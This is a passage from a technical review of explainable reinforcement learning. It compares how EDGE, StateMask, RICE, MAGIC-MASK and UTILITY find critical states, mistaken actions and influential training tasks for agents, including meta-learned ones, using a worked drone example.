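If the second part alone predicted the result, any weights with the same total would predict it equally well, and the individual weights would be meaningless. The penalty wouldn't help choose between them, because it is the same for all positive weights with the same total. This concern is plausible because Guo and colleagues found that, in Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the learned similarities between episodes sorted them into wins and losses. Still, the random-action tests suggest that the weights contained some information about individual steps, most clearly in Pong.

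The same tests show that a model can predict the return accurately and still be worse at finding critical states. In Pong, EDGE and a recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to its inputs, both predicted the winner correctly 99.9% of the time. Replacing the agent's actions with random ones at the 30 steps EDGE ranked most important lowered the win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for the attention network's top 30.

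A lost game of Pong shows why the distinction matters to someone trying to repair an agent. EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake may have been an earlier move, and it may have been too late to reach the ball by the highlighted steps.

The evidence from the grid world is less clear. The Deep State Identifier gave frames around the opening of a door an average score of 80.7 when the agent already held the key and 67.1 when it did not. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector has learned how the key and the doors depend on each other. But the scores alone can't rule out another explanation, that holding the key makes a good return easier to predict because it shows that an earlier step succeeded.

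Taking random actions at the selected steps can show whether those steps affect the return. Guo et al. and Liu et al. do this only to check a finished explanation, whereas *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) uses random actions to find the critical states.

### Long episodes, rare failures and new agents

Cheng and colleagues argue that EDGE's statistical model has too little capacity and works poorly for agents with long episodes. Three of them, Wu, Guo and Xing, had also worked on EDGE. The published tests of EDGE used episodes of at most 200 steps, so they don't show how it performs on longer ones. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on Seaquest games that averaged about 2,650 frames, but 10,000 of these games took up 706 GB, and the random-action tests covered only Pong.

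Cheng and colleagues also blame errors in predicting the final reward, which can be especially harmful when failures are rare. One of the networks that Guo and colleagues compared with EDGE predicted the result of Pong games with 88.9% accuracy, yet it identified none of the lost games. If only one in 50 of the drone's flights goes to the bad corner, a model that always predicts success is right 98% of the time but provides no information about the flights that need explaining.

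*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) adds that these methods depend on the quality of the recorded episodes, so they are limited in scoring states that the recordings don't contain. For the drone, these could include states along the route to the right of the pillar, if it has never flown there.

Reports differ on how much computation EDGE needs to explain a new episode. According to Cheng and colleagues, it has to build a separate model for each one. Guo and colleagues report that an explanation for Pong takes about 0.002 seconds, since the weights are already known after training. Training took about seven minutes per pass through the data, or roughly 12 hours for the 100 passes they used. On these figures, a new agent requires hours of training, but further episodes of the same agent can be explained quickly.

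Meta-reinforcement learning produces a new agent each time it adapts to a task. The point-navigation policy in the original MAML experiments adapted after 20 episodes, about a thousandth of the number EDGE used to explain one fixed Pong player. Pooling flights from many tasks would reduce the number needed from each, but the predictor could then predict returns just by recognizing the task. If flights to the corner usually go badly, it will predict a low return from any frame that shows the drone heading there, whether or not the drone's action in that frame makes a difference.

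## Finding critical states by randomising actions

StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds critical states by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. A step is critical if this changes the return a lot, and unimportant if the return stays about the same. In their example, Pong, the agent can move its paddle anywhere for several steps just after hitting the ball without changing the outcome. When the ball is about to come back, one wrong movement can lose the point.

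Testing every step of every episode separately would take a huge number of replays. StateMask instead trains a second neural network, the state mask, to find the states where random actions make no difference.

### How StateMask works

In each state, the mask outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent takes the action it chose. If it outputs 1, the agent instead takes a random action, chosen uniformly from the other actions. At the pillar, the drone can only go left or right and would go left, so an output of 1 always sends it right.

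For each state, the network computes the probability of outputting 1, then samples 0 or 1 accordingly. The state's importance score is the probability of outputting 0. Because the score depends on the state rather than its position in the episode, the pillar can score highly whenever the drone reaches it. EDGE's fixed weights don't allow this.

The agent's policy stays fixed throughout, so it is treated as part of the environment when reinforcement learning trains the mask as if it were an agent with two possible actions. The method requires access to the agent's observations and actions, but not its weights or value function. It also requires a setting where random actions do little harm, which usually means a simulator.

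Let *J*(π) be the agent's expected return and *J*(π, *m*) its expected return with mask *m*. The objective is

minimise over masks *m*:  | *J*(π, *m*) − *J*(π) |

A mask that always outputs 0 is a useless solution to this, because it never randomises an action, so the difference is zero and every state counts as critical. Cheng and colleagues exclude it by requiring the mask's average output to be at least some constant *c*. In training, this sparsity requirement becomes a bonus of *w* times the probability of masking, which favours randomising actions in states where doing so does not affect the return.

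In five of their ten test environments, however, they set *w* to zero, so nothing in the objective rules out the useless solution. They report that explanations for Pong and for the robot contest You-Shall-Not-Pass were about equally good for values of *w* from 0 to 0.01, although the bonus made the masks randomise more often. One possible reason is that an untrained mask already randomises in many states, and training does not push its output to change where the action is irrelevant. If so, the scores of unimportant states would depend partly on the network's initial weights.

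### What the monotonicity theorem guarantees

The absolute value makes training awkward. When the masked return is below the agent's own, training should raise it, and when it is above, training should lower it, so it could swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a condition under which an update can't widen the difference. Write *J*(old) and *J*(new) for the masked return before and after the update. If

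*J*(old) ≤ *J*(new) ≤ 2*J*(π) − *J*(old)

then *J*(new) is at least as close to *J*(π) as *J*(old) was. If the drone scores −60 by itself and −80 with the mask, the new masked return has to be between −80 and −40.

Nobody knows *J*(new) before flying with the new mask, so the method uses a surrogate, an estimate *Ĵ* calculated from flights with the old one. Its error is at most *C* × *D*, where *C* is a constant and *D* is the largest change in the mask's output probabilities in any state, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The theorem says that the difference can't grow if

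*Ĵ* − *CD* ≥ *J*(old)  and  *Ĵ* + *CD* ≤ 2*J*(π) − *J*(old)

The training algorithm maximises *Ĵ* subject to an upper limit of this kind. A multiplier grows whenever *Ĵ* exceeds the limit, and once the multiplier passes 1, the updates lower the masked return instead of raising it.

Even with this guarantee, the difference may stop shrinking at a local optimum well above zero. The guarantee's conditions also can't hold if the masked agent starts out better than the agent itself. For example, if *J*(old) is −50 and *J*(π) is −60, the new return would have to be at least −50 and at most −70. This could easily happen with an agent that fails because of its own bad choices.

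The algorithm also takes shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover. It limits the average change in the mask instead of the largest, by clipping the updates as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The bonus for masking can also outweigh a loss of return. The difference still fell steadily during training in all ten environments.

More importantly for explanation, the theorem covers only the return. A mask can preserve the return exactly and still give wrong importance scores, as the mask that never interferes does. After training, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5.17% on average, ranging from 0% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. These small differences suggest that the masks seldom randomised actions where doing so would lower the return. But CartPole was one of the environments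 with *w* at zero, and a mask that never interfered would also have scored 0% there.

### The fidelity score and the ten environments

To test whether the highlighted states really matter, Cheng and colleagues use EDGE's random-action test on the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps in each episode. They reverse the sign of its score, so that higher is better:

fidelity = log( fraction of the largest possible change in return / fraction of the episode randomised )

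Suppose one method picks out 4 steps around the pillar in a 100-step flight, and random actions there change the return by 40% of the maximum. The score is log(0.40/0.04), or about 2.3. If another method picks a run of 20 steps that changes the return by 80% of the maximum, it scores log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. The score therefore measures influence per step, and a method can score higher by picking a shorter run with less influence overall. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so random actions that improve a bad flight count as much as ones that worsen a good flight by the same amount.

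If the return doesn't change, the formula gives minus infinity. *RICE* uses the average change in return, which makes this less of a problem. It also chooses the run differently, by sliding a fixed-length window along the episode and picking the position where the average importance is highest.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two value-based methods, one that ranks states by their value *V*(*s*) and another, LazyMDP, that ranks them by the highest action value minus the average. The ten environments were CartPole, Pendulum, Pong, two robot contests, StarCraft II, Connect 4, tic-tac-toe, the board game Breakthrough, and DouDizhu. They used each method to explain 500 episodes per environment and ran the whole experiment three times. StateMask had the highest average fidelity in every environment and at all four percentages. Its lead over EDGE was especially clear in DouDizhu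 and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's trouble with long episodes. They published the scores as bar charts without listing the values.

The consistency is impressive, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. EDGE has to use the same weights for all 500 episodes, while the other methods score each episode separately. LazyMDP needs action values, which the agents in at least four of the games did not provide, so Cheng and colleagues approximated them. They also cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for ranking by *V*(*s*), but HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap in value between the best and worst actions. They did not test that measure, and the closest one they tested is LazyMDP's.

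Some of StateMask's explanations look more useful than those from methods that predict the return. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, StateMask rated the early building decisions as critical and the final attack as unimportant, since the opponent's army was already gone and the remaining units would attack automatically. A return predictor might well favour the final attack, because it reveals who won. In a Connect 4 game that a half-trained agent lost, StateMask identified the agent's second-to-last move as critical. After that move the agent could no longer avoid losing, but it would still have had a chance if it had played in another column. Cheng and colleagues chose these two games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often the explanations are this good.

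They also showed 41 people videos of the robot contest Kick-And-Defend, highlighting the steps that each of the four methods picked as critical. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% preferred StateMask's explanation, and for a weaker agent 59% did. The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the result doesn't show that the highlighted steps were the critical ones.

### Training and testing with the same operation

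StateMask learns from random actions, and the fidelity score also uses them to test it. Neither EDGE nor ranking by *V*(*s*) has that advantage, so part of StateMask's lead may come from the choice of test. The check on preserved returns is even closer to StateMask's training, since it measures the training objective again on new episodes. This kind of check randomises actions in non-critical states and tests whether returns stay about the same. Cheng and colleagues describe it in their 2025 survey as the dual form of the usual fidelity test. It could be a fair test of EDGE, but for StateMask it mostly shows that training worked.

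High fidelity is still good evidence that random actions at the highlighted steps change the return. During training, the mask learns where random actions are harmless, whereas the test applies them over an unbroken run of steps it marks as critical. A mask that had learned nothing about which steps influence the return would not be expected to score well.

But an engineer may want to know about a different change. Suppose the drone has ten motor commands at the pillar and only one takes it to the right. That command leads to −20, and the other nine, including the one the drone chooses, lead to −60. Replacing its choice with one of the others at random gives about −55.6 on average, a change of only 4.4 points. In the earlier example, nine commands lead to −20 and the tenth, a dive into the floor, leads to −200. If the drone chooses one of the nine safe commands, a random replacement gives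 −40 on average, a change of 20 points.

By this standard, the dive state is more than four times as important as the pillar state, even though the drone would never choose to dive and could have gained 40 points at the pillar. A mask trained on random actions would tend to rank the two states this way, and a fidelity test that also uses random actions would tend to confirm the ranking. Replacing the drone's command with the best available one would rank the pillar state first, because no other command would improve on the drone's choice in the dive state.

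Games with known good moves allow a more independent check. In a Connect 4 game that the agent won, StateMask marked the opening move as important, and Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that opening in the centre column usually gives an advantage. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one move in one game. Retraining an agent from the highlighted states also tests them, although whether the agent improves depends on more than the quality of the explanation.

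### RICE's simpler objective

*RICE* removes the absolute value. Its mask uses the same replacement rule, but training simply maximises the masked agent's return, with a small bonus α for every step at which the mask outputs 1:

maximise over masks *m*:  expected sum of (reward + α × mask output)

The bonus again prevents the useless solution in which the mask never interferes. Ordinary PPO can train this mask without estimating the agent's own return or adjusting a multiplier. RICE reports that this reduced training time by an average of 16.8% over eight tasks, with the same number of samples for both methods. On a simulated driving task, training took about 24.7 hours instead of 30.5.

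The eight tasks were controlling four simulated robots, mining cryptocurrency, defending a network, driving, and altering malware to get past a detector. On all of them, the simpler mask had about the same fidelity as StateMask, and both did better than randomly chosen steps. Changing α from 0.0001 to 0.01 made little difference. As in the StateMask paper, the scores appear only in charts.

The simplification depends on an assumption that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. If so, masking can't raise the return, and bringing the masked return as close as possible to the agent's return means making it as high as possible. The proof uses a standard identity:

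*J*(π, *m*) − *J*(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average over states of [ *p*(*s*) × *A*(*s*) ]

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability that the mask randomises the action in state *s*, and *A*(*s*) is how much a random action gains there, on average, compared with the agent's own choice. The expression averages over the states the masked agent visits, with later ones counting for less. If *A*(*s*) is never positive, the expression can't be positive either.

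*RICE* defends the assumption by noting that a trained policy should do much better than an untrained one. This is reasonable for the overall return, but the proof works only if the assumption holds in every state. It fails at the pillar with two options, where the drone's choice leads to −60 and the random replacement to −20, so *A*(*s*) is +40.

### Hidden mistakes and cancelled effects

Suppose the drone must also pass through a narrow doorway later, whichever way it goes round the pillar. It handles the doorway well, and a random action there would lower its score by 40 points. The mask can randomise the drone's actions at the pillar, the doorway, both or neither.

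| Where the mask randomises | Return | Absolute difference from −60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −60 | 0 |
| Pillar only | −20 | 40 |
| Doorway only | −100 | 40 |
| Both | −60 | 0 |

RICE's objective favours randomising only at the pillar, because this gives the highest return. The pillar then gets a low importance score, so the explanation leaves out the mistake that ruined the flight and highlights the doorway, where the drone did nothing wrong.

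StateMask's objective has a different problem, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. It may miss states whose effects offset each other. Randomising at both places in the flight leaves the return at −60, just like randomising at neither, and any bonus for masking breaks the tie in favour of both. The two most influential states in the flight would then count as unimportant. Effects can also cancel out across episodes, because the objective compares average returns. A mask that raises the return in some flights and lowers it by the same amount in others would appear to change nothing.

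Neither problem could occur under RICE's assumption, because every term in the identity would be zero or negative, and there would be no gains for the mask to exploit or to cancel the losses. Both problems therefore come from states where the agent does worse than a random choice. Randomising at the pillar and the doorway separately would reveal the influence of both, as the middle rows of the table show, but would take extra flights for every state of interest.

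Some experimental evidence suggests that dropping the absolute value matters. Cheng and colleagues tested a mask that maximises the masked return plus a bonus for masking, which is almost the design RICE later adopted. They used weak agents in four games. Three of the agents came from halfway through training, and the fourth was the least successful of three published penalty-kickers. The table gives the difference between the masked and original returns as a percentage of the original.

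| Game | StateMask | Maximising the masked return |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger differences to the masked agents playing better than the originals. The simpler mask also had lower fidelity for these agents. The researchers suggest that this mask randomised actions in the states where the agents were going wrong. The identity predicts this, but they did not check it by labelling the agents' mistakes and counting how many the mask had hidden.

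The finding seems to conflict with RICE's report of similar fidelity on eight tasks, most likely because the agents differed. RICE studied agents whose training had stalled. Such agents may rarely do worse than chance in any state, whereas half-trained agents may do so often. A policy that has adapted badly to the corner could be more like the half-trained agents, so StateMask's original objective is the safer choice in that case, even though it doesn't prevent cancellation.

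### Masks for several agents

Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend the idea to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent has its own mask, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the agent takes its chosen action. Otherwise, it takes a random one. The agents share lists of the states where their masks randomised the action, so that each can concentrate on states the others haven't covered.

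Their stated objective is to minimise the expected value of |return − masked return|. With the absolute value inside the average, a rescued flight can no longer cancel a spoilt one, although effects within a single flight still can. However, the loss function they give for training the mask is

(average mask output − 0.5)²

This objective contains no rewards, and a mask that output 0.5 in every state would minimise it without distinguishing any state from another. The published algorithm adds a term for preserving the reward but does not give its formula. Unlike StateMask, the method also trains the policy together with the mask. This may help the agents learn, but an engineer who wants to explain a failed policy needs that policy to stay unchanged.

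Maliha and Hougen randomised actions at the critical steps that each method found in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving simulation. The reward fell by 15.0% to 16.2% with their method, 12.7% to 13.4% with EDGE, and 11.6% to 12.4% with StateMask. EDGE did better than StateMask in all four environments, whereas Cheng and colleagues, using their fidelity score, had found that StateMask did better in three of them.

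Several problems make these figures hard to rely on. The agents were trained with different methods and reached different rewards, so the drops may reflect differences between the agents as well as between the explanations. For each of the four rival methods, the reported change in the policy under random actions is identical in all four environments, which would be surprising in such different tasks. The text also says that larger reward drops are better, then calls the method's own drops the smallest when they are the largest. The result needs to be replicated before it can count against StateMask.

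### What a mask would need for an adapted policy

No experiment with StateMask, RICE or MAGIC-MASK involved an agent that adapts to a new task. One obstacle is the amount of experience needed to train a mask. Cheng and colleagues trained their masks for 20,000 steps in Pong, 20 million in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million in StarCraft II. Adaptation in the original MAML navigation experiment took at most 2,000 steps, so explaining an adapted policy could take far more experience than the adaptation itself, unless a single mask worked for many such policies.

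Trial flights raise another difficulty, because they matter mainly for what the drone learns from them. Finding which trial steps were critical to that learning would require the mask's objective to use the return of the final flight, and the drone would have to adapt separately from each masked set of trial flights.

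## Telling a mistaken action from an influential state

The drone handled the doorway well and made a mistake at the pillar, yet a measure of influence would rank the two equally high. An engineer who wants to repair the drone needs to tell them apart. In each of the three invented states below, the drone has two possible actions.

| State | *Q* of the action taken | *Q* of the other action | Value gap | Effect of swapping the action | Misleading level |
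|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone makes its only mistake in B. The value gap ranks A far above B, and so does the size of the change when the action is swapped, which the fidelity score measures. The last column shows the highest available value minus the value of the action taken, a measure from *UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025). It is positive only in B.

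With two actions, the mistake can also be identified by the plus sign in the swap column, but with more actions a mistake may not produce a plus sign. If B had a third action worth 0, a random replacement would be worth 2.5 on average, so swapping would lower the return by 1.5, as if the drone had chosen well. The misleading level would still be 1, because the action worth 5 would still be available.

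The value gap mixes two quantities:

max *Q* − min *Q* = (max *Q* − *Q* of the action taken) + (*Q* of the action taken − min *Q*)

The first bracket is what the agent lost by its choice, and the second is what it avoided losing. In A, the whole gap of 10 is in the second bracket, so A is a good place to protect the drone from gusts of wind but a bad place to change its behaviour. Liu and Zhu similarly object to repairs that steer an agent away from influential states, because the agent may earn its high return in those states.

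### UTILITY's two-level explanation

UTILITY is a method for explaining why a trained agent falls short of the best possible return and then retraining the agent. It needs recorded episodes, the true reward function, and an environment for running new episodes, but not access to the agent's policy or value function.

The high-level explanation uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function for which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Liu and Zhu use a maximum-likelihood method, which looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. The method also produces a policy that imitates the agent. They then compare the inferred reward with the real one.

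Their example also uses a drone, which starts in the lower-left corner of a map and should reach a goal in the upper right. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The trained drone misses the goal. On a heat map, the reward that would make its flight optimal looks very different from the real reward.

A difference between the two maps is weak evidence of a fault, though, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Flying straight to the goal is optimal for a drone whether the reward is 1 at the goal or rises steadily along the way. Liu and Zhu describe the difference as the agent's misunderstanding of the reward, but a drone might also miss the goal because it never reached it in training and so had no reward to learn from. Liu and Zhu raise a different concern, that people can't easily read an inferred reward when states and actions have many dimensions.

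The low-level explanation is meant to remain readable in such cases. It lists individual state-action pairs, scored by the misleading level:

*l*(*s*, *a*) = max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

A pair from the recorded episodes is a **misleading state-action pair** if *l*(*s*, *a*) is above zero, and UTILITY reports the *K* pairs with the highest levels. In the map example, *K* is 5, and the explanation is five points on the drone's path, with arrows showing the direction it took when it should have flown toward the goal.

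The misleading level scores state-action pairs instead of states, so at the pillar it is 40 for going left and 0 for going right. The value gap there is 40 whichever way the drone goes.

Liu and Zhu also considered flagging actions that an optimal policy would avoid. They rejected this because the optimal policy is unknown, and used *Q* under the agent's own policy instead.

### The link to policy improvement

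The policy improvement theorem justifies the choice of *Q*. If a policy switches in every state to the action with the highest *Q*, its expected return can't fall.

The same reasoning shows what it means to have no misleading pairs at all. If an agent takes only actions with the highest *Q*, the value of each state equals the highest *Q* there. It follows that

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × average over next states *s*′ of [ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

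This is the Bellman optimality equation, and only the *Q*-function of an optimal policy satisfies it. An agent that falls short of the best return must therefore have a misleading pair in some state.

That state may not appear in the recordings. Liu and Zhu's theorem is about an agent that never visits a misleading pair, but their proof requires the condition to hold in every state, including those the agent never reaches.

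Suppose a drone can go left at the start, which ends the flight with a return of 6, or right, which leads to a second choice between returns of 10 and 0. If it went right, it would then choose the 0. Given that later choice, going right is worth 0, so going left has a misleading level of 0. The drone always goes left, and its recorded flights contain no misleading pair, even though it gets a return of 6 when it could get 10.

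A second drone has the same bad habit but goes right at the start and gets a return of 0. Its misleading levels are 6 for going right and 10 for the second choice. The 6 is correct in the sense that going left would raise the return from 0 to 6 if nothing else changed. But the best flight begins by going right, so an engineer who could also repair the second choice should leave the first one alone.

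UTILITY retrains the agent under a limit on how often it takes the listed pairs. If the limit were zero and both pairs were on the list, the second drone could never make the flight that is worth 10. Recomputing *Q* after the second choice has improved would solve this, because going right would then be worth 10. Liu and Zhu mention that the procedure can be repeated but analyse only one round.

An identity like the one behind RICE's proof shows where the missing return lies. Without discounting, and for drones that always make the same choice in the same state,

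best return − agent's return = sum over the states on the best flight of [ *Q*(best action) − *Q*(agent's action) ]

where *Q* again assumes the agent's own later behaviour. For the first drone, the sum is (0 − 6) + (10 − 0) = 4. The states that account for the shortfall are on the best flight, and a drone that performs badly may never have been near most of them.

### Estimating *Q* from an imitation

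UTILITY treats the agent as a black box, so it can't run the agent's own policy to estimate *Q*. Instead, it runs the imitation policy for many episodes from each of many state-action pairs and trains a neural network to predict the average return.

The explanation depends most on the imitation in the situations where the imitation is least reliable. UTILITY requires the value of going right to calculate the misleading level of going left at the pillar. If the recordings don't include that route, the imitation's behaviour there is a guess.

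Random errors in *Q* also make correct actions look like mistakes. In state C, both actions are worth 3. Suppose each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. One time in four, the estimate will be 2 for the action taken and 4 for the other, which gives a misleading level of 2, twice the true level in B. With ten equally good actions, the same misleading level would appear about half the time.

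The simulated robots in Liu and Zhu's experiments choose motor commands from a continuous range, so almost any command will be slightly worse than the best one. A level just above zero therefore means little, and the explanation depends on ranking the larger levels correctly. Liu and Zhu judged the explanations by whether the return rose after retraining, and did not compare the listed pairs with a set of known mistakes.

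### Mistakes before and after adaptation

Each robot in those experiments learned a single task. With a meta-learned agent, we can look for mistakes both in the trial flights it adapts from and in the flights it makes after adapting.

If the policy is fixed after adaptation, the definition applies unchanged and identifies the actions that lost return in the final flight, such as the left turn at the pillar. As with a mask, this takes many episodes compared with adaptation itself, because UTILITY has to run many from each of many state-action pairs and estimate *Q* again for every adapted policy.

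In the trial flights, a mistake is an action that leaves the drone with poor data, so whether an action is a mistake depends on which return is used to judge it. Suppose the drone is approaching the corner on a trial flight and can turn back or continue behind the pillar.

| Action on the trial flight | Return of the trial flight | Return of the final flight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | −40 | −60 | −100 |
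| Continue | −55 | −20 | −75 |

Turning back has a level of 40 if only the final flight counts, 25 if both flights count, and a misleading 0 if only the trial flight counts. Researchers use the first two objectives. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the aim of meta-training as maximizing the expected return of the adapted policies, while *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) adds up the returns of all episodes on a task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* points out that, with the summed objective, a policy may sacrifice return in early attempts if what it learns increases return enough later. If we scored the trial flight only by its own return, we would count such a sacrifice as a mistake.

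For MAML, a trial action affects the final flight only through the gradient step. Its value would be

*Q* of a trial action = expected *J*ᵢ(θ + α*ĝ*)

where *ĝ* is the gradient estimated from a set of trial flights in which the drone takes that action in that state. With 20 flights of 100 steps each, the action is one of 2,000 that contribute to *ĝ*. Its effect may be too small to detect, so it could be more practical to compare whole flights or routes.

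An exploratory action can also turn out badly without being a mistake. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) trained memory-based agents to choose between two levers. One lever always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing, and the agent had ten pulls to find out which was which. The trained agents pulled a random lever first and the rewarding one from then on, for an average total reward of 9.5.

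Someone who already knew which lever pays would value the two possible first pulls at 10 and 9, so the wrong pull would have a misleading level of 1. But for an agent that doesn't know, both pulls are worth 9.5 and neither is a mistake. To judge exploration fairly, *Q* therefore has to average over all the tasks still consistent with the agent's experience.

For a memory-based agent, earlier experience also has to be part of the state. In a second experiment by Alver and Precup, the goal was at one end of a corridor, and the agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. The correct move from the starting point therefore depends on what the agent found earlier. UTILITY's imitation takes only the current state as input, so it would blend runs to the left and to the right into one policy. Giving it the full history should prevent this.

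Alver and Precup argue that the memory acts as a belief about which task the agent is facing. To test this, they trained other agents, erasing their memory between episodes but telling them after the first episode which task they faced. These agents behaved much like the originals, which suggests that the useful information in memory was the identity of the task.

The drone may act sensibly for the goal it has inferred, but have inferred the wrong goal. A list of misleading actions could omit this kind of failure. Alver and Precup use the idea to explain failures that other researchers had reported. For example, they attribute poor performance with rare rewards to a lack of evidence for updating the belief. But each of their own experiments had only two tasks, and they did not test these explanations or rank any states.

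No known study identifies misleading pairs, or ranks critical states by any other measure, for a meta-learned agent. When Liu and Zhu turned to meta-reinforcement learning in their 2026 paper, they explained poor adaptation through training tasks instead of states.

Even a perfect list of mistakes, from either kind of flight, would not show what in training caused them. Two drones trained on different sets of goals would have identical lists for the same task if they ended up with the same policy.

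Tracing a behaviour back to training takes a different method. *BXRL* (2026) describes one that starts from a numerical measure *m* of the behaviour, such as the probability of going left at the pillar. Each training record *z*, one step of the agent's experience, then gets the score

*I*(*z*) = ∇*m* · ∇*L*(*z*)

where *L*(*z*) is the training objective for that record and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way. The scores show which records did most to make the behaviour more or less likely, but only in the current round of training. If a record changed the policy in a way that led the agent to collect better data later, the score leaves that effect out.

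## Finding critical training tasks with learned weights

To decide which simulations to run again, the drone's engineers need to know which of the 300 training goals matter most for the corner. Liu and Zhu (2026) look for such tasks by changing how much each one counts in training. They search for the task weights that would have produced a meta-policy that adapts well where the current one fails. The critical tasks are the ones with the largest weights.

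Researchers had already chosen or weighted training tasks to get better models. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020), in *Information-theoretic Task Selection For Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found that a well-chosen subset of the training tasks can make learning faster and improve performance on test tasks. Fu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-RTL*, criticize most meta-learning methods for treating all training tasks alike, regardless of how closely they relate to the target task. Liu and Zhu's contribution is to use the weights to explain an existing meta-policy.

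### Training inside, weights outside

Liu and Zhu's abstract describes critical tasks only in words, so the formulas here follow a secondary summary of their paper, which gives roughly the following procedure.

1. Pick the poorly adapted tasks, on which the finished meta-policy does badly after adaptation.
2. Give every training task *i* a task weight ωᵢ, the factor by which it counts in the training objective.
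3. Find the meta-parameters that are best for the weighted objective.
4. Choose the weights for which these meta-parameters give the highest return on the poorly adapted tasks.
5. Rank the training tasks by weight and call the top *N* critical.

With the return after adaptation as the measure of success, steps 3 and 4 are

outer problem: choose ω to maximise Σⱼ *J*ⱼ(θⱼ′) over the poorly adapted tasks *j*, adapting from θ(ω)

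inner problem: θ(ω) = the θ that maximises Σᵢ ωᵢ *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′) over the training tasks *i*

This is a bilevel optimisation, which *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) defines as an optimisation problem with another as a constraint. MAML already has this form, with adaptation nested inside meta-training. Here, all of meta-training is the inner problem and the search for weights is the outer one.

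Equal weights give ordinary MAML. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which θ is best, so the examples below use nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

The choice in step 1 affects all the later steps. If the engineers chose by raw return, they would include the distant goal with the heavy load, and the search would put some of its weight toward a task with little room to improve. According to the secondary summary, Liu and Zhu's method is sensitive to how a poorly adapted task is defined, among other choices.

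### How to compute the outer gradient

The weights affect the return in the corner only through the meta-parameters θ(ω), so the outer gradient depends on how θ(ω) would change if one training task's weight increased slightly.

Write *M*ᵢ(θ) for *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′), the return on task *i* after adapting from θ, and *L*(θ) for the sum of these returns over the poorly adapted tasks. At the end of inner training, the weighted gradients cancel:

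Σᵢ ωᵢ ∇*M*ᵢ(θ) = 0

A slightly larger ωᵢ upsets this balance in the direction of ∇*M*ᵢ(θ), and θ has to move until the gradients cancel again. If *H* is the weighted sum of the second-derivative matrices, Σₖ ωₖ∇²*M*ₖ(θ), then θ moves at a rate of −*H*⁻¹∇*M*ᵢ(θ) per unit of extra weight. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂ωᵢ = −∇*L*(θ) · *H*⁻¹∇*M*ᵢ(θ)

A training task gains weight when more training on it would move the meta-policy in a direction that raises the return on the failed tasks.

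This approach, called implicit differentiation, requires a lot of computation for large policies. For a network with 10,000 weights, *H* has 100 million entries, which include third derivatives of the return because *M*ᵢ already contains a gradient step.

A cheaper approach runs inner training for a few steps and differentiates through those steps alone. For a single step of size β from θ₀ to θ₁, the gradient is

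∂*L*/∂ωᵢ = β ∇*L*(θ₁) · ∇*M*ᵢ(θ₀)

This needs no *H*, but it leaves out how the rest of training would respond to the new weight. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) cites work on both approaches. The secondary summary doesn't specify which one Liu and Zhu use for the task weights.

Either way, the inner solution will only be approximate. In UTILITY, where the outer variable is a change to the reward function, Liu and Zhu also stop inner training early and use the approximate policy to compute the outer gradient. Part of their error bound shrinks only with longer inner training, not with more outer steps. They note that a bilevel problem is ill-defined if the inner problem has several best solutions with different outer scores, and they prove that UTILITY's inner problem has only one best solution.

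That proof doesn't cover the meta-parameters of a neural network. Two runs with the same task weights but different random seeds could produce meta-policies with quite different returns in the corner, and the outer search might treat the difference as an effect of the weights.

### Three goals on a line

The one-weight drone, with its position θ on a line and a return of −(θ − *g*)² for a goal at *g*, makes it possible to solve both problems by hand. Suppose the training goals are at 0, 1 and 4, and the drone does badly on a goal at 3. The inner problem then has a single solution, the weighted mean of the training goals:

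θ(ω) = 0 × ω₀ + 1 × ω₁ + 4 × ω₄

The outer problem is to bring this mean as close to 3 as possible. The last column of the table uses an adaptation step size of 0.25.

| Weights on the goals at 0, 1 and 4 | Meta-parameter | Return at 3 before adaptation | Return at 3 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5/3 | −1.78 | −0.44 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
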